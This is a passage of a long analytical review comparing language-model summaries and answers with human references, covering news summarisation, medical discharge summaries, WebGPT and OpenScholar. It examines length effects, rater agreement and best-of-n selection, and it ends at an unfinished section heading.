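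Crowd workers then rated 100 of the new summaries by the same criteria as before.

| Source of the summary | Faithfulness (0–1) | Coherence (1–5) | Relevance (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing references | 0.64 | 3.59 | 3.45 |
| Freelance writers | 0.93 | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Instruct Davinci | 0.98 | 4.26 | 4.40 |

The model scores far higher than the existing references in every column. Its lead over the freelancers is about 85% smaller in both faithfulness and relevance, and it falls slightly behind them in coherence. The model's scores are the same in both comparisons because Zhang and colleagues reused them from the first round of ratings. Its summaries in that round were either one or three sentences long, depending on the dataset, so these figures don't yet control for length.

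### Asking for 25 words to get 50

The researchers wanted the freelancers' and the model's summaries to be the same length so that they could compare them directly. Instruct Davinci regularly exceeded word limits, writing about 50 words when asked for 25. In the pairs that raters compared, the freelancers' summaries averaged 53.2 words and the model's 52.0.

Matching lengths in this way has an advantage over regression because raters compare texts of about equal length, so nobody has to estimate how they would have chosen if the lengths had matched. However, the texts in a single pair could still differ in length. A model told to write 25 words may also pick out fewer points than if it were allowed 50, then go over the limit by spending extra words on those points. If so, the method put the model at a disadvantage, though a model that followed length instructions better would have avoided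 it.

The raters were five newcomers from Upwork and one of the six summary writers. Each judged the same 100 pairs without knowing which summary was whose, and could call a pair equal. Overall, they preferred the model's summaries and the freelancers' equally often. They also judged which summary in each pair contained more facts, and the result was again close to even, with the freelancers ahead 51.1% of the time.

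However, the raters hardly agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.32 for the number of facts and 0.07 for overall preference. Zhang and colleagues report that some raters consistently favored the model and others the freelancers. The tie therefore came partly from averaging opposite preferences, and six other raters might well have given either side a modest win.

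The styles differed widely, which gave raters plenty to disagree about. Instruct Davinci stitched together passages from the article, copying an average of 12 words at a time, compared with two for the freelancers. In ten pairs that the researchers analysed by hand, the freelancers never copied a whole sentence, although nobody had asked them to paraphrase.

The writer who stayed on as a rater paraphrased much as the others did, yet preferred the model's summaries 57% of the time. This is only weak evidence, since someone choosing at random in 100 pairs would reach 57% or more about one time in ten. But if people tend to write in one style and prefer to read another, a model that imitates their writing will learn the style they like less. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on preferences might exploit this difference, but say the idea needs more analysis. They couldn't test it on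 Instruct Davinci because they didn't know exactly how OpenAI had trained it.

### How much the writers changed

With new human summaries, the model went from an easy win to a tie, at 50%. The researchers changed several things at once, so better writing doesn't explain all of the difference. The new summaries of BBC articles were more than twice as long as the old ones, and their writers could see the opening sentence. The final comparison also used model summaries of a different length and different raters, who chose between two texts instead of scoring them as raters had in earlier rounds. Nobody tested the old references in that final comparison, so they have no win rate to compare with the 50%.

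Still, the ratings make it unlikely that the old references scored poorly mainly because they were short. The CNN/Daily Mail highlights already averaged roughly 50 words, about the length the freelancers were asked to write, yet raters gave them only 3.20 for coherence. On XSum, the model wrote one sentence, as the BBC journalists had, and scored 4.28 for relevance to their 3.00. Its sentence may have been about five words longer, since GPT-3's one-sentence BBC summaries averaged 28 words in the experiment by Goyal and colleagues, but that difference seems too small to explain the gap in relevance or the one in faithfulness. The old references' original purpose, and the removal of the headline or opening sentence that went with them, better explain the low scores.

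The freelancers set a reasonable but not especially high standard. They were competent writers, but they had 15 minutes per article and weren't required to have news experience. A newspaper editor with an hour might have beaten the model. Instruct Davinci was also an early model, so we can't tell from the tie how later models would have done against the same six writers.

### "Summarization is (Almost) Dead"

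A few months later, Pu, Gao and Wan (2023) reached a much more favourable verdict on the models in *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*. They compared human summaries with those of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on five tasks: single news articles, groups of articles, dialogue, computer code, and English articles with Chinese summaries. Each task had 50 items and two raters, all graduate students, who compared every pair of summaries for each item. In all five tasks, the raters preferred the models' summaries to the human ones.

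The team also had annotators count the sentences that the source text contradicted or didn't support.

| Task | Human references | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Single news articles | 13 | 8 |
| Groups of news articles | 62 | 5 |
| Chinese summaries of English articles | 15 | 16 |
| Dialogue | 15 | 5 |
| Code | 46 | 9 |

The human references contain 151 such sentences and GPT-4's summaries contain 43. Most of the difference comes from two tasks, code and groups of articles. On the other three tasks, the references contain 43 and GPT-4's summaries 29.

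Pu and colleagues used newer models and a wider range of tasks than the freelancer experiment, and their articles were too recent to be in the models' training data. But they deliberately built their datasets the way earlier researchers had, so the human text again came from existing sources. The English news references came from sites such as the Daily Mail. The Chinese ones were machine translations of those references that a graduate student corrected. One of the human summaries they print consists of three headlines separated by semicolons. Another, about a death at a Disneyland car park, opens with "They found a woman" and doesn't mention the police until its last sentence.

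The error counts should be treated with the same caution as those for XSum. In the two tasks where the human references did worst, 73% and 89% of their faults were details that weren't in the source, and Pu and colleagues didn't report how many of these were false. Some were certainly errors. For example, the Disneyland reference says that two people had died in three months, but the article says only "the last several months".

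The team also didn't match lengths or report an adjustment for them, so longer summaries could partly explain the preference for the models. The raters agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.56, where zero means chance agreement. This figure also covers comparisons between models, and it isn't directly comparable with the alpha of 0.07 among the raters who judged the freelancers' summaries. Still, raters would be expected to agree this well if many of the texts had obvious faults.

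The two results are compatible. Language models in 2023 wrote better summaries than the ones researchers had been taking from websites, while an earlier model had only matched freelancers who were paid to write summaries. Pu and colleagues tested stronger models, so part of their result may reflect real progress, and GPT-4 might have beaten the freelancers too. We can't tell from their experiment, because it included no commissioned summaries.

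The claim in their title was mainly about research. They looked at 100 recent summarisation papers, found that about 70% proposed a new method and tested it on standard datasets, and argued that such work had become largely pointless. They wanted future tests to use reference summaries written by human experts. In a later re-test, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), human references kept an advantage in informativeness and faithfulness.

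## Frontier-model summaries against expert references (2026)

In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, five of the leading models of early 2026 lost to human summaries by a wide margin, although they were far stronger than the model that had tied with freelance writers on news articles. The documents were mostly much longer than a news article, and the human summaries were better than those that models beat in 2023. Some of the human summaries in the 2026 comparison also had advantages over the models, so the size of the human lead needs checking.

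### Six summaries of each document

The documents came from five existing datasets: Chinese web novels, scientific papers, groups of ten news articles about one event, recorded conference talks, and EU laws in 24 languages. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 each summarised every document. The human text included in the dataset served as a sixth summary.

Three crowd workers rated the summaries of each of the 1,820 documents. They saw the source and all six summaries in random order, and weren't told that a person had written one of them. They first scored each summary from 1 to 5 on informativeness (how much of the key information it contains), faithfulness (whether its claims are accurate), coherence and conciseness. Then they ranked all six by overall quality, without ties.

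The human text ranked above the model's in 66% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. It scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the models' texts on informativeness and faithfulness, but 0.13 to 0.25 points lower than GPT's and Claude's on coherence. The models' errors could be small and plausible. When the researchers asked for an abstract of their own paper, Claude named the wrong measure of rater agreement and counted eight linguistic metrics instead of seven.

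The raters agreed closely on every dimension, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.70 and 0.84, while raters in the freelancer study reached only 0.07 on overall preference. But the 2026 team had selected its raters for agreement. It admitted only the 167 of 787 candidates whose scores tracked an expert's on 20 test documents, and later dropped raters who drifted from the others. The remaining raters applied one standard consistently, but other readers might not share it.

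The researchers derived the win rates from rankings rather than from direct choices between two summaries, counting each summary as the winner over every summary ranked below it. A rater who put the human text first gave it five wins at once. Three rankings for each of 1,820 documents make 5,460 rankings and 27,300 pairings of a human text with a model's, but those pairings provide much less independent evidence than 27,300 separate choices would.

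The models' summaries also resembled one another. All five models used a less varied vocabulary and simpler sentences than the human writers, and followed the order of the source more closely. A rater who liked the human text for being different would have ranked it above all five. Because the rankings allowed no ties, even a slight preference counted as a full win. These factors would not produce a human lead if raters had no preference for the human texts, but they make 66–90% hard to compare with the freelancers' 50%, which came from direct choices between two texts.

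### Where the human texts came from

Language models helped write the references for the novels. For *CNNSum*, Wei, Yan and colleagues (2024) had several commercial models write a synopsis of each chapter. Their 23 annotators then picked out the key events and combined them in their own words, in at most 500 or 600 words. The team accepted some loss of coherence in exchange for more information. In a reversal of OpenAI's book study, the annotators worked from chapter synopses, while the models had to handle as many as 128,000 tokens at once. A reference that beats a model's summary of a novel is therefore the joint work of people and models, produced in stages.

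For the conference talks, the references were abstracts that the speakers had written for their papers. *What Is That Talk About?* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) paired these abstracts with videos that averaged under seven minutes. The speakers knew the whole paper, while the models had only the video and a transcript.

The references for the scientific papers were news reports from the website Science X. *SciNews* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) says that researchers or their institutions contribute these reports and editors revise them. The reports are competent professional texts, but their writers wanted to interest the public and, unlike the models, had no instructions to preserve details such as confidence intervals.

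The EU summaries come closest to expert-written references for this task. They are official texts that follow drafting guidelines, which recommend 500 to 700 words for the key points. However, *EUR-Lex-Sum* (Aumiller, Chouhan and Gertz, 2022) reports that 20–30% of them cover several laws. The dataset pairs each of these summaries with only the longest law, so the reference can contain information that the models never received.

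*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* doesn't explain what its raters read as the human summary for the news articles. The news dataset has no human-written summaries. Huang, Laban and colleagues (2023) built it in *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights*, with questions and answers that GPT-3.5 generated and people checked. *Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries* (2025) also describes it as articles with questions.

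Reddit posters and BBC journalists had been at a disadvantage because they wrote for another purpose. In 2026 the human writers often had an advantage instead, because they had extra information or help from models.

### New summaries written to the models' instructions

The researchers also commissioned 120 new summaries, 24 for each dataset, mainly because the models might have seen the published references in training. The new summaries also test whether the original references were unusually weak or strong.

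The writers were 81 crowd workers, not professional summarisers. They received the same detailed prompts as the models and had up to two hours per document. They could consult books, papers and Wikipedia, but not AI tools. The table shows how many points, on the five-point scale, the human summaries scored above the average of the five models on the same documents.

| Material | Informativeness: original → new | Faithfulness: original → new |
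|---|---|---|
| Chinese novels | 0.40 → 0.45 | 0.34 → 0.38 |
| Scientific papers | 0.34 → 0.43 | 0.37 → 0.45 |
| Groups of news articles | 0.38 → 0.44 | 0.32 → 0.38 |
| Conference talks | 0.35 → 0.39 | 0.29 → 0.32 |
| EU laws | 0.45 → 0.51 | 0.38 → 0.44 |

The human lead grew in all ten comparisons, but never by more than 0.09 points. By contrast, when freelancers replaced the old news references in 2023, the human score for relevance rose by 0.81. The 2026 references were evidently about as good as those a careful, instructed crowd worker could write, so they were not weak as the earlier ones were. The new summaries also remove the doubt about the news dataset and show that the human lead doesn't depend on speakers' inside knowledge or on model-written synopses.

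This is the strongest evidence in the study, but it has gaps. With only 24 documents per dataset and no reported significance test, the small increases could be due to chance. To qualify, the writers had to score summaries much as the experts did, so they knew the criteria the raters would use. According to the prompt for the novels, the text may exceed 100,000 Chinese characters. Reading that much in two hours would leave no time to write and would require reading more than 800 characters a minute, which is faster than most people can read for detail. The paper mentions no check on whether the writers obeyed the ban on AI.

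The wider lead could also reflect longer texts. The prompts set no word limit, though the researchers capped the models' output at 1,024 tokens. They don't report how long the new human summaries were.

### Were the original references shorter?

The researchers did compare lengths for the original references. They divided the number of characters in each summary by the number in its source, and the human texts had the lower ratio in all five datasets, which means they were shorter than the model summaries of the same sources. If raters favour longer texts, the human texts won despite that disadvantage.

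The reported differences in this ratio, from 0.03 to 0.20, are too large to be plain ratios. A 1,024-token summary of a 32,000-token novel is about 3% of the novel's length, so the difference would barely reach 0.03 even if the human summary were empty. The researchers may have rescaled the numbers. The direction of the differences is plausible for the novels, talks and scientific papers, because their references were short enough for a model's summary to exceed.

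It is harder to believe for the EU laws. Their reference summaries average about 800 words in English, and *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, gives a similar figure for the German versions. A limit of 1,024 tokens allows roughly 770 English words, and usually fewer in other languages, so the average reference was at least about as long as the longest summary a model could write. Humans also had their greatest lead in informativeness on EU law, and the limit may be part of the reason.

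Longer summaries could also have hurt the models' scores. The instructions to raters suggest a middling faithfulness score for a summary with one or two imprecise statements, regardless of how many correct ones it contains. At the same rate of error, a longer summary will have more mistakes and score worse. Janakiraman and Ghoraani (2025), in *An Empirical Comparison of Text Summarization*, found a similar conflict when they had 17 older models write summaries at three lengths. Factual consistency was best at 50 tokens, while perceived quality was best at 150.

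### Model judges and automatic fact checks

The five models also served as judges, with each model's scores for its own summaries excluded. The human texts won 70% to 95% of pairings, slightly more than they did with human raters. These results are only partly independent of the human ratings, because the judges' prompt repeats the raters' definitions and scoring examples almost word for word. They suggest that anyone who applies those criteria will notice the difference in content, but they are not evidence that the criteria reflect what readers need.

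The judges favoured their own summaries. Including each model's marks for itself cut the human lead over Claude on faithfulness from 0.49 to 0.26. Because Claude's marks made up a fifth of that average, they must have been about 1.15 points more favourable to its own summaries than the other judges' marks. Even with the models' marks for themselves included, the human texts stayed ahead of every model on informativeness and faithfulness.

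The researchers also ran four automatic fact-checkers, which split each summary into claims and look for evidence in the source and on the web. The human texts scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. But a web search may find the published reference itself, which would make any claim in it appear supported.

When only the source counted as evidence, the human texts still led by about 0.06 in four datasets. They fell behind on the scientific papers, scoring 0.69 against the models' average of 0.74. Science writers, like the BBC journalists, add background that isn't in the source.

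### Why the verdict changed

The researchers attribute part of the difference from earlier studies to how people rated the summaries. When raters give a single overall preference, each decides privately how much a missing fact matters compared with an awkward sentence. They notice fluency immediately, but they find errors and omissions only when they check the source. Separate scores expose this trade-off. In this study, human writers scored higher on content, while some models scored higher on readability.

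That is a good reason to score dimensions separately, but it doesn't explain why the human texts won this time. They also won the overall ranking, which is a single preference. The freelancer study scored summaries by dimension too and found nearly the opposite pattern. Scoring the dimensions first may have made the 2026 raters think harder about content before ranking. Testing this would have required a second group of raters who ranked the summaries without scoring them.

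Document length is a better explanation. When the researchers divided the scientific papers into three groups by length, the human lead in informativeness, as scored by the model judges, grew from 0.18 points for the shortest papers to 0.54 for the longest. The lead in faithfulness grew from 0.26 to 0.57. Even the shortest papers had at least 2,000 words, while CNN and Daily Mail articles average well under half that. Models can therefore tie with humans on short news articles and lose to them on long documents, even though the 2026 models were much better.

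The references had also improved, and the prompt affected the results. On a subset of 120 documents, the human texts won 75% of comparisons on informativeness when the models received a one-sentence instruction, 71% when they received the detailed prompt, and 66% when they first listed the main claims and their evidence. Between the first and last of these conditions, the human lead fell by 40% on the log-odds scale, from 1.10 to 0.66. Some of that drop may be chance in a sample this small, but it suggests that models might close more of the gap by working through a long document in stages, as the novel annotators did.

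### Doctors as summarisers

In medicine, comparisons with professionals range from a win for the model to a narrow win for the specialists.

The model did best in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, which covers the part of a discharge summary that recounts the patient's stay. Physicians revised accounts of 100 admissions to meet a quality standard, changing on average 31.5% of the model's version and 44.8% of the physician-written version. The physician-written versions may have been weak references. The paper describes such accounts as increasingly long, redundant and inaccurate, and *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* cites more than fifteen years of research finding that discharge reports are often incomplete.

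*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports closer results from a Dutch hospital. Eight clinicians compared 292 pairs of summaries without knowing who had written which. Both kinds had a median total score of 14 out of 15, but the physicians' summaries were more complete and the model's more concise. Despite the equal medians, both reviewers of a pair trusted the physician's summary more often (95.5% of cases) than the model's (85.3%).

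Hiding the author's identity matters in these comparisons. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers chose among research abstracts that were written by humans, edited by a model or generated by one. When readers knew which was which, 55% chose the edited version, but there was no significant difference when they didn't know.

In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026), the specialists narrowly won with summaries they had written for the test. Ten academic headache specialists, with an average of 22 years' experience, each answered one clinical question in 200 to 300 words with citations. Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 answered the same questions using a system that searched medical literature. Each specialist then judged the answers to five questions that other specialists had answered.

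They preferred the specialist's answer in 26 of 50 cases (52%), about twice the 25% expected by chance with four answers. Its average rank was 3.1, where 4 is best, equivalent to winning 70% of pairwise comparisons. But the individual scores for the specialists and Sonnet didn't differ significantly. They were almost identical for correctness (9.14 and 9.12 out of 10) and the same for conciseness. The specialists' lead in usefulness, 8.14 to 7.34, just missed significance.

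The judges also identified the human answer 64% of the time, so knowing or guessing the author may have swayed some of them. The models worked from the abstracts of published articles, while the specialists could draw on full papers and their own patients. The judges particularly valued the clinical experience evident in the specialists' answers and details such as medication doses.

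## Answers to questions: Reddit users, hired researchers and scientists as the reference

Answering a question, unlike summarizing a document, usually requires finding the information first. WebGPT, the question-answering model that Nakano and colleagues built at OpenAI in 2021, is a useful case because raters compared its answers with two kinds of human answer. They preferred WebGPT's answers to the top-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time, but to answers from people OpenAI had hired only 56% of the time.

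### One model against two groups of writers

Almost all the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. WebGPT is a version of GPT-3 that uses a text-only web browser. At each step it receives the question and the current page as text, then issues a command to do something such as search, follow a link, scroll, or save a passage as a reference. When it stops browsing, it writes a paragraph or so that cites the passages it saved.

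The hired writers used the same browser with almost the same commands, and spent about 15 minutes on each question. Most had at least an undergraduate degree. OpenAI paid them by the hour and checked their work during a trial period. The model learned to browse and answer from about 6,000 of their demonstrations. Their answers to questions outside the training set served as reference texts.

On the log-odds scale, the model's lead is 0.80 over the Reddit answers and 0.24 over the demonstrators' answers, a difference of 0.56, or 70% of the larger lead. If one scale of quality applied to all three groups of answers, the demonstrators' answers would beat the Reddit answers about 64% of the time. Nakano and colleagues didn't report that comparison.

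The paper includes all three answers to one randomly chosen question, which asks why we decided that certain words were "bad". The Reddit answer has 34 words and recommends a podcast. The model's answer, at about 130 words, explains that each word has its own history, then names the usual categories, such as bodily functions and insults about religion or skin colour. The demonstrator wrote about 270 words, mostly on obscenity law and the origins of a few slurs, with little about ordinary swearing. Almost any direct answer would have beaten the podcast recommendation. The demonstrator's answer is harder to beat, though it strays from the question.

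### What changed besides the writers

The demonstrators' answers were probably better than Reddit's, but the drop from 69% to 56% doesn't measure how much better, because Nakano and colleagues also changed the raters, the instructions and the model's answers.

Raters compared the model's answers with the demonstrators' answers using the same detailed procedure that OpenAI had used to collect training data for the reward model. They could mark how well the references supported each claim before giving an overall verdict, and each comparison took about ten minutes. Unsupported claims mattered most, followed by whether the answer addressed the core question, whether it added anything helpful, how coherent it was, and how much of it was irrelevant.

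For the Reddit comparison, OpenAI hired new raters and gave them about a page of instructions for judging which answer was more accurate, which was easier to follow, and which would help the asker more. OpenAI also removed all citations and references from the model's answers, because Reddit answers don't usually have any.

These changes had mixed effects on the result. Removing the citations probably helped the Reddit users, because citations could have impressed raters. Dropping the detailed rules also helped them, since those rules would have penalised them for not citing sources. But some Reddit answers contained links that raters weren't allowed to follow. The change of raters may also have mattered, because the reward model had learned from people applying the detailed procedure, which gave the model an advantage when raters applied that procedure again. New raters might have preferred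 the model's answers to the demonstrators' less than 56% of the time.

Nakano and colleagues consider the comparison with the demonstrators more meaningful, for four reasons. Raters can check facts more easily when both answers cite sources. Detailed instructions make it clearer what the raters are judging. Blinding works better because the model and the demonstrators write in a similar style, while Reddit answers are easy to recognise even when the model's answers have no citations. Finally, the demonstrators were aiming for the qualities the raters judged, while many questions on the forum get only a few "low-effort answers".

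Raters only had to judge whether a source supported a claim, so they could miss errors in the source itself. In the example about bad words, the demonstrator copied a dictionary website's statement that certain racist comparisons go back "hundreds of centuries". That would be tens of thousands of years, but a rater who trusted the website could have accepted it.

### Choosing the best of 64 answers

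The model that won 56% had a large advantage over the demonstrators. It answered each question 64 times, browsing again each time, and the reward model picked the answer to submit (best-of-n sampling), while the demonstrators made only one attempt.

When Nakano and colleagues tested the effect of this selection directly, raters preferred the selected answers to single answers from the imitation-trained model 68% of the time, a lead of 0.75 in log-odds. The selected answers led the demonstrators' answers by 0.24, so the imitation-trained model's single answers would have trailed the demonstrators' by 0.51, winning about 37% of comparisons. This estimate, which again assumes a single scale of quality, suggests that selection raised the model's answers from worse than the demonstrators' to slightly better.

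Under ideal conditions, the best of 64 answers would win 64 of 65 comparisons. But raters are inconsistent, and two of OpenAI's contractors agreed on only 73% of comparisons. Some of the benefit may also have come from browsing rather than writing, since 64 sessions give a model many more chances to find a good source.

A model trained by reinforcement learning with the same reward model, but without selection, won only 58% of comparisons against the imitation-trained model. The gap was originally larger, but much of it disappeared when the researchers tuned the imitation-trained model's training length and sampling temperature more carefully. A poorly tuned imitation-trained model can exaggerate the benefit of preference training, much as a weak human reference can.

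### How long were the answers?

Nakano and colleagues don't report average answer lengths, but *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2023) gives some, calculated from the comparisons that OpenAI shared. The demonstrators' answers averaged 112 words and the models' 137. The models' average combines many versions of WebGPT, so it may not be accurate for the version that won 56% of its comparisons.

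Xu and colleagues give no length for the Reddit answers in OpenAI's test, and other samples of Reddit answers vary too much in length to provide a reliable estimate. Human answers averaged 300 words in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021), which tested an earlier system on questions from the same forum, but 108 words in a newer sample that Xu and colleagues collected. WebGPT's answers could therefore have been somewhat longer than the Reddit answers or less than half as long.

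The model's answers were 22% longer than the demonstrators', which could matter because the model's lead was so small. If the odds of winning rose in proportion to length, the extra words would account for 0.20 of the model's 0.24 lead in log-odds, and the adjusted win rate would be 51%.

The raters' choices suggest that length had a weaker effect. Xu and colleagues examined 637 comparisons between demonstrators and three versions of WebGPT, excluding ties. The longer answer won 52% of them, barely more than chance. The demonstrators won 61%, presumably because two of the three versions were weaker than the best one. The models wrote more on average but lost more often, so the 52% could hide a mild preference for length, though probably not a strong one. When the raters judged coherence alone, they chose the shorter answer 62% of the time.

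The 56% is also uncertain because the comparisons were split among three versions. If the split was equal, each version was compared with about 250 demonstrator answers, and at that sample size 56% is only about two standard errors above 50%.

### Specialists compare GPT-3 with popular Reddit answers

WebGPT's raters had references to check but were not specialists in the subjects. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, most raters were computer science graduate students who were often unfamiliar with the topics. They could use Wikipedia, but the answers came without supporting documents, and they spent about two minutes on each pair. Unlike WebGPT's raters, they preferred the Reddit answers, choosing the earlier system's answer in only 23% of comparisons.

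Xu and colleagues instead hired 13 experts, each with a degree and work experience in one of seven fields, to compare highly upvoted Reddit answers with answers from a version of GPT-3 that had no browser. The experts took 15 to 30 minutes per question and explained each choice in writing. The questions dated from the second half of 2021, after the model's training data ended.

| Field | Experts | Model's win rate | Median words, model | Median words, Reddit |
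|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 2 | 90% | 105 | 66 |
| Law | 1 | 90% | 112 | 73 |
| Physics | 2 | 65% | 71 | 56 |
| Technology and computing | 1 | 60% | 91 | 105 |
| Biology | 3 | 53% | 74 | 56 |
| Chemistry | 1 | 50% | 61 | 101 |
| History | 3 | 24% | 72 | 68 |

Xu and colleagues report a win rate of 61.8% for the model, which is the average of the seven win rates. This average gives one lawyer's ten judgments as much weight as 45 judgments by three historians. Across all 145 judgments, the model won 78, or 54%. Without history, it won 67 of 100, close to WebGPT's 69%.

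Historians were the only experts who clearly preferred the human answers. In history, the human answers compared with the model's averaged 356 words, while the model's averaged 85. The Reddit medians in the table don't show how long those human answers were, because they include answers that Xu and colleagues compared only with other Reddit answers. Many of the history questions came from a separate forum, AskHistorians. The model did best in economics and law, where its median answer was more than 50% longer than the median Reddit answer. Across all comparisons, including those between two Reddit answers, the experts chose the longer answer 68% of the time.

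The experts' explanations make it unlikely that they simply liked long text. Xu and colleagues compared 50 of these explanations with 50 comments from WebGPT's raters. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and WebGPT's raters 20 times. In both groups, the most common deciding reason was that an answer was easy to understand. Completeness was the deciding reason in 12 of the experts' explanations and six of the WebGPT raters' comments. WebGPT's raters more often chose an answer for its conciseness or specific detail. These differences might explain why length predicted the experts' choices much better than those of WebGPT's raters, although the two groups judged answers to different questions from different models.

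Judges who prefer more complete answers can also reward doubtful additions. Asked why people go bald on top but keep hair at the sides, GPT-3 gave two causes, a hormone and exposure to the sun. The Reddit answer gave one theory, scalp tension. An expert preferred GPT-3's answer because it covered both hormonal and environmental causes. The expert also noted that about 95% of baldness is hereditary, which neither answer mentioned.

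The study also tested whether votes identify the best Reddit answers. Experts preferred a highly upvoted answer to one with fewer votes 62.4% of the time on average, and only 40% of the time in technology and computing. So for many questions, the top-voted answer that OpenAI used as its reference may not have been the best one.

One reason is that voters and raters look for different things. *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.17 million answers from Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu. Popular answers stood out for emotional appeal and memorable phrasing, while explicit reasoning was slightly more common in unpopular ones. But when the researchers asked language models for answers that would attract more votes, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanation. The researchers then built a method that finds and rewrites over-explained passages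 in a model's answer. People preferred the rewritten answers to real ones from the platforms 67.4% of the time, so a model can beat this kind of reference without explaining everything at length. People were still more likely to think that the real answers were written by humans.

### Scientists with an hour for each answer

*OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) used more demanding human references. Twelve doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers wrote 108 answers to questions about the research literature in computer science, physics and biomedicine. Each writer had at least three years of research experience and several publications. They could use ordinary and academic search engines but no AI tools, and spent an average of 56 minutes on each answer, almost four times as long as OpenAI's demonstrators spent.

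OpenScholar searches 45 million open-access papers and gives the most relevant passages to a language model. The model drafts an answer with citations, writes up to three comments on how to improve it, searches again if something is missing, and revises. Asai and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4o and with a much smaller model of 8 billion parameters. They also tested GPT-4o alone, without search.

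Sixteen scientists, including the twelve who had written answers, judged the results, but none judged answers to their own questions. The win rate in the table counts a tie as half a win. The last two columns show the system's lead over the scientists on five-point scales.

| System | Wins / ties / losses | Win rate | Coverage | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 32% / 14% / 54% | 39% | −0.2 | +0.4 |
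| OpenScholar with the small model | 51% / 12% / 37% | 57% | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70% / 7% / 23% | 73% | +0.9 | +0.8 |

The best system's lead over the scientists, 1.02 in log-odds, is larger than WebGPT's lead over Reddit users. The larger lead doesn't show that the scientists are a weaker reference than Reddit users, because OpenScholar was newer than WebGPT and did a different task.

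GPT-4o alone wrote better-organised answers than the scientists did but lost most comparisons with them. In a separate check, 79% of the papers it cited in computer science and 95% of those in biomedicine didn't exist. Adding OpenScholar's search and revision raised its win rate from 39% to 73%. Preference training can't explain this improvement, because the underlying model was the same.

The small model's results point to coverage even more clearly. Raters found its answers less well organised than the scientists' and less relevant to the question, by 0.4 points, but still preferred them more often than not. The model had learned by imitating answers that a larger model had written with OpenScholar and then filtered for quality. The scientists' writing therefore did not limit what it could imitate.

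The scientists had expertise and a reasonable amount of time, but their instructions didn't fully match what the raters judged. Asai and colleagues asked them to answer the question, support each statement that needed a citation, and copy the relevant passage from the source. The instructions set no length and didn't mention coverage, which raters later scored partly by the amount of information. A scientist could therefore follow the instructions with a short, direct answer and still get a low mark for coverage.

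### Cutting the model's answers to the scientists' length

In the 2024 paper by Asai and colleagues, OpenScholar's answers were 2.4 times as long as the scientists' with GPT-4o and 2.0 times as long with the small model. *Nature* published a later version in February 2026. According to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026), that version gives averages of 1,447 and 706 words for the two systems and 424 for the scientists, or ratios of 3.4 and 1.7. The ratios differ between the two versions, but in both the answers differ enough in length that it could have affected the result.

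To test this, Asai and colleagues randomly selected 50 questions and prompted GPT-4o to condense its OpenScholar answers to under 300 words. The condensed answers averaged 333 words, which the researchers describe as close to the human average. That is about a fifth shorter than the scientists' answers, if their published average of 424 words also holds for these questions.

Raters preferred the condensed answers or called a tie in 75% of cases, compared with 76.8% for the full-length ones. The researchers conclude that length alone doesn't explain the model's lead.

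This is probably right, although they don't report how many of the 75% were ties. If the share of ties stayed at 7%, the win rate, counting each tie as half a win, fell only from 73% to 72%, and length explains less than a tenth of the lead in log-odds. If ties rose to 20%, the win rate fell to 65%, and length explains about two fifths. The lead would disappear only if half of all comparisons were ties. But the sample is so small that chance alone could easily move the 75% by ten percentage points in either direction.

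Condensing a finished answer is also a different test from asking for a short one. GPT-4o wrote a long answer from everything it had found, then chose what to keep. This gave it an advantage over the older GPT-3 model in the news experiment, which had to aim for 25 words from the start. So the test controls for the length of the final text but not for the work behind it. The scientists could also have written long drafts and cut them, but they would have had little time for it because they had only about an hour to search, read and write.

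Raters gave the condensed answers 4.6 out of 5 for coverage, slightly more than the 4.4 they had given the full-length ones. Removing more than half the words can't have added information, so the difference may come from the choice of questions, or raters may have scored coverage by whether an answer included the main points, which are easier to see in a short text. In their comments, they often wrote that both the condensed answers and the scientists' needed more detail, so at least some of the extra length had been useful to them.

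The length test can't show whether the answers were correct. Raters spent an average of five minutes on each comparison. Based on the published averages, a pair made up of one of the longer model answers and a scientist's answer runs to almost 1,900 words, too many to read closely in that time, let alone check. Asai and colleagues assessed citations separately and acknowledge that raters may have focused more on writing quality than on accuracy. Some raters noticed that the system cited outdated papers or missed the most representative ones.

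Ai2, the research institute that developed OpenScholar with the University of Washington, has since extended the approach to more comprehensive research reports (Ai2, *Now in Nature*, 2026). A scientist would need far more than an hour to write a reference that could be fairly compared with such a report.

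## Assistant replies and fiction by professional writers (2022–2026)

OpenScholar recruited scientists for their expertise, while two other studies recruited people for their writing skill. The earlier study asked them to write as a helpful assistant, and the later one asked them to imitate famous authors. Raters without special training slightly preferred the models' texts in both studies. In the fiction study, trained writers also judged the texts, and they strongly preferred the human ones until the researchers trained a model on the famous authors' books.

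### Freelancers in the assistant's role

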